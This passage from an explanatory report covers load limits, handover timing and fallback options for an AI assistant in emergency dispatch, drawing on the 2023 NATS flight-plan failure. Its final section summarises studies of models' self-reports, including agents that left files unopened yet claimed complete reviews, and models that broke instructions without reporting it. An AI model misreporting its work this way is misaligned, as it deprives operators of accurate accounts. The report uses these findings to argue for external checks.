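The service wanted at least 95% of lists to be right. A curve fitted to the results falls to 95% at about 66 cases, with a margin of 61 to 72, so the service set the limit just below 61.

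A load limit can falsely reassure operators if they think nothing goes wrong below it. At 60 cases, an assistant that rewrites the list every minute would produce about two wrong lists an hour. The statement therefore includes the success rate, and operators should keep comparing the two counts on quieter shifts too.

A load limit depends on the task, but it is still worth stating for one job under specified conditions. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied widely even between prediction tasks built from the same dataset, and concluded that users must validate a model for each task separately. A single limit therefore can't cover everything a model does. If the service also uses the assistant to summarize phone calls, it needs a second statement.

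A load limit also stops being valid when the model changes. The service can ask its supplier to keep the version fixed until a retest, and the software can hide the old limit if the version no longer matches the one tested. Until the retest, the service could cap the load at what its staff can handle without the assistant.

### When to begin

A handover takes time, and the load keeps rising while it happens. If *L* is the load limit, *r* the increase in open cases per minute (new cases minus closed ones) and *t* the handover time in minutes, the operator should begin at

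*L* − *r* × *t*

If the limit is 60 cases, the load grows by four cases a minute and taking over takes three minutes, the operator needs to start taking over at 60 − 4 × 3 = 48 cases. An operator who waited until 60 would not be ready until the load reached 72.

The answer is sensitive to both estimates:

| Increase per minute | Begin at, if handover takes 3 minutes | Begin at, if it takes 5 minutes |
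|---|---|---|
| 2 cases | 54 | 50 |
| 4 cases | 48 | 40 |
| 8 cases | 36 | 20 |

The handover time should be long enough for nearly all operators to understand the cases and take over. The rate should come from a forecast if there is one, because a storm can double the rate within minutes.

Even with perfect estimates, the rule doesn't account for how many cases the person can manage. It only ensures that they are ready before the assistant reaches its limit. Someone who can manage 20 cases can't take over 48, let alone the 60 there will be when the handover is complete. For one person to take over everything, the handover would have to begin at 20 − 4 × 3 = 8 cases, when the assistant is hardly needed.

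A failure in British air traffic control shows how large this gap can be. On August 28, 2023, software that processes flight plans for NATS, the company that controls most UK airspace, shut down. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software typically handled 700 to 800 in a busy hour, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). This was conventional software, and load didn't cause the fault. The software couldn't process the route in a single flight plan, which contained a three-letter code that stood for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

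Controllers had four hours of processed flight data stored, but NATS estimated that staff could keep it accurate by hand for only about two hours, because too many plans would have changed by then. More warning helps only briefly if people can't do the work as fast as it arrives.

### Handing over or reducing the load

The figure of 48 is therefore best understood as the point at which to do something, and a full handover is often the wrong thing to do. This table compares some alternatives in the example, assuming that holding routine cases cuts the increase from four a minute to one:

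| Action at 48 open cases | Time until an assistant has 60 cases | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 minutes | – |
| A dispatcher takes 20 cases after 3 minutes | 8 minutes | The dispatcher has no room for more |
| Hold routine cases | 12 minutes | 36 cases are waiting by then |
| Split the cases between two copies of the assistant | 18 minutes | Related cases may end up on different lists |

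Holding routine cases and giving 20 cases to a dispatcher would together provide about 32 minutes. By then, 96 routine cases would be waiting, so this works for a short surge but not a long night.

**Refusing or delaying new work** is the fastest remedy when the work can wait. NATS limited UK airspace to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00, but let some priority flights leave without waiting for a slot. The limits couldn't hold back aircraft already in the air, so staff concentrated on keeping those flights' data up to date. Similarly, holding new emergency cases doesn't help with the ones already open. Delays can also create work. Airlines tend to change more flight plans during disruption, and people waiting for an ambulance may call again.

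**Splitting the work** helps most when the cases are separate. At an airspace capacity workshop, a participant quoted in ICAO's *Day 3 AirspaceCapacity* (2025) pointed out that dividing airspace into more sectors adds capacity but also makes controllers coordinate more with their neighbours. For the dispatch service, ten calls about one flooded street should stay together. Moving the whole list to a spare copy of the assistant would not help, because the copy has the same limit. NATS had a backup system in a separate room, but it ran the same software and received the same flight plan, and both systems shut down within about 20 seconds.

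**Adding staff** works if they are already nearby. In the example, 60 cases need three dispatchers, and a fourth would be fully occupied five minutes later. NATS calculated that it would need about 200 more people, at £10.75 million a year, to match 80% of the software's capacity by hand in the busiest seven months. It also expected that typing so much by hand would introduce an unsafe number of errors. The review panel agreed that the extra staff weren't justified, but told NATS to look for smaller improvements. People on call at home may arrive too late. The engineer who had to restart the flight-plan system took an hour and a half to reach the site.

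**Handing over only some cases** makes better use of a person who can manage 20. The remaining problem is which cases to choose. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best rule for a model that can either answer a question or pass it to a human expert. If the model's answer has a probability *h* of being right, it should pass the question on when

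*h* < 1 − *M* / *c*

where *c* is the cost of a wrong answer and *M* is the cost of giving the experts one more question, including the delay this causes for later ones. If a wrong answer costs 100 units and an extra question costs 5 when the experts are free, the model should pass on anything it is less than 95% likely to get right. When a queue raises the extra cost to 30, the threshold falls to 70%. A case with an 80% chance of being right would go to an expert on a quiet afternoon but stay with the model in a busy hour.

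This means accepting more AI errors when people are busiest, which may be the best available choice for minor cases. For a possible heart attack, an error might do 1,000 units of harm, and the threshold would still be 97% with the same queue. In tests with a small Qwen model on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts answered each question before the next arrived, but was essential when they were slower.

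Experts get tired and can make mistakes, but Saketos and colleagues assume they are always right. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was normal. One case can't show that the workload caused the error, but it is a good reason to test how many cases a dispatcher can handle rather than assume a number.

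**A safe stop** prevents further wrong output. The NATS software shut down because it couldn't determine whether one flight plan was faulty or many, and this kept bad data away from controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel found no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure. However, the failure affected more than 700,000 people and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million. Emergency calls keep coming when a dispatch service stops its assistant, so the service needs a simpler fallback, such as the call system's own list, and enough people to use it.

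### Who is responsible for what

An operator can't measure a load curve during a shift, and a developer can't know how many dispatchers are on duty. The work divides roughly like this:

| | Before use | During a shift | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publish load curves and typical failures | Make overload produce an error instead of a partial answer; announce updates | Investigate failures that deployers report |
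| Deployer | Measure the limit on its own work; decide when to act; arrange staff | Keep the load count accurate; give operators authority to hold work | Review alerts and retest |
| Operator | Practise working with and without the assistant | Act at the stated load | Record what happened |

The FAA already divides duties this way for human air traffic controllers in the US. Its *Monitor Alert Parameter* sets a number for each sector of airspace that triggers an alert when traffic is likely to become too heavy to handle efficiently. Staff can change the number for storms or broken equipment. Both the traffic managers and the controllers' area must agree to any change to the baseline number, and the managers must record the reason. The managers look at least an hour ahead, preferably 1.5 to 2.5 hours. They must pass on every red alert with a recommended action, but a yellow alert only if their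 analysis shows that service will suffer.

The managers keep a log of red alerts for 45 days, including the staffing at the time and any action they took. They later check whether the action helped. If the same sector keeps causing alerts, they look for a lasting solution, such as changing its boundaries. An emergency service that reached 48 cases every Friday would likewise need a different staffing plan rather than a weekly handover.

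The FAA has also had to revise how it calculates its load limits. Its *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters*, a notice in force until February 2019, replaced a formula based on average flight times through a sector with one based on controllers' workload. Since limits for people need updating, it would be strange to reject limits for AI systems because they need updating too.

The deployer should also decide in advance who will be in charge during a failure and when to call the developer. During the NATS failure, nobody was in overall charge. Engineers followed the normal steps for seeking help and didn't contact the software's manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer then found a solution in about 30 minutes.

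Developers may worry about revealing commercial information, but the dispatch statement contains nothing about the supplier's servers, customers or training methods.

### Written limits, live displays and automatic triggers

A written limit is easy to provide, and operators can study it before a shift. But it works only if they know the current load and remember to check it against the limit, which is hardest when they are busy.

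With a live display of the caseload, operators don't have to count cases. The display should take its figure from the call system, because the assistant's own list would leave out any cases it had dropped. It should also show how fast the load is rising or falling, since operators don't need to act at 48 cases if the number is falling. If the display predicts a busy period, it should suggest a simple response, for the reasons found in the drone experiment.

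Operators also need to see when the system has changed how it works. Google's *Handling Overload*, a guide for engineers, recommends that an overloaded service consider giving less accurate or less complete answers to save computing, for example by searching only a small part of its data. These reduced answers can be better than no answer, but a load limit measured in normal operation doesn't apply while the service is giving them.

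An automatic trigger works even if nobody notices that the load is too high. Some AI tools already have one for long inputs. Docker's software for running AI agents shows how full the context window is and, by default, summarizes the session when estimated use passes 90%. This mainly prevents the window from overflowing, so a deployer that wants to protect accuracy may need to set a lower threshold based on its own tests.

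Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a similar trigger, a token count that deployers set. The system writes the summary during the request that reaches this count, so the user has to wait. Deployers can instead request a summary in the background, but then they need their own software to determine when to do so. For an emergency service, the background method would be better, because a pause is most harmful when many cases are open.

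A trigger will sometimes act needlessly. If the increase of four cases a minute stops two minutes after the count reaches 48, the count will peak at 56, which the assistant could have handled. Holding a few routine cases for two minutes matters little, but pulling three dispatchers away from other work matters a lot. The service can therefore automate the hold and let a person decide whether to reassign dispatchers. It should also end a response at a lower count than the one that starts it, such as 40, so that the system doesn't switch back and forth around 48.

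### Whether a model can report its own overload

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that asking the assistant whether it has too much to do, though simpler, would produce unreliable answers, and that load itself can make a model more confident.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Shift*. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, how confident it was in its own unfinished solutions to maths problems. It gave the highest confidence score to 62% of the solutions when the prompt contained only the problem, and to 90% of the same solutions when about 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came first. The added text also made the model check itself less. When the researchers removed the last 64 tokens of some solutions and let the model continue, it ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 46% of the time with the long text and 21% without it. The experiment used irrelevant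 text rather than a crowded list of cases, but a warning that depended on the model's confidence would have become less likely as the load rose.

Models tend to be overconfident to begin with. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models judge finished repairs to software that the same model had written:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
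|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These models are about a year old, but the problem persists in some newer ones. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and by 15 on a harder set. GLM-5.2 and the smaller models in the test lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their performance fell.

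Doubt in the middle of a task isn't a much better warning. When copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed its unfinished repairs, their average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The drop was similar for repairs that later worked and those that didn't. In an earlier experiment for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents about their progress after every step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. An operator therefore can't rely on either rising or falling confidence.

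Confidence at the end of a task is more useful. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on long research questions. At the end, a successful attempt had a higher confidence score than a failed one 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was at most 60% halfway through and below 70% when the work was 90% done. The models often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early confidence was about searches they didn't finish. A deployer can use the final score to decide which answers to check or redo, but it comes too late to begin a three-minute handover.

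Confidence scores can help rank answers even when the percentages are wrong. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using them this way and recalibrating them before treating them as probabilities. Asking models about something other than confidence may work better. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) covered 12 models and 38 tasks and found that models' reports of their effort and ability predicted correct answers better than their confidence did. Kaddour and colleagues found that telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. None of these tests varied load, so a deployer would need to repeat them near its own system's load limit.

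Models can also fail to mention work they skipped. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files that fitted in their context windows. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80% of those runs, it claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work.

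Splitting the work between agents made complete reviews more common in six of these models, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading. The researchers found the gaps by comparing each agent's report with a record of the files it had opened. A deployer can make the same comparison with an ordinary program.

The best evidence for self-reports comes from OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions, and rewarded the report only for honesty. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to report it only 4.4% of the time on average. Most of these misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't recognise its mistake. The second cause seriously limits self-reports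 of overload, because a model that has lost track of a case may not detect that anything is missing.

A self-report can therefore justify reducing the load early, but not exceeding the limit. If the dispatch assistant reports at 35 cases that it can't keep up, the operator should reduce its load, even though the limit is 60. If it reports at 65 that everything is fine, the operator should still apply the limit.
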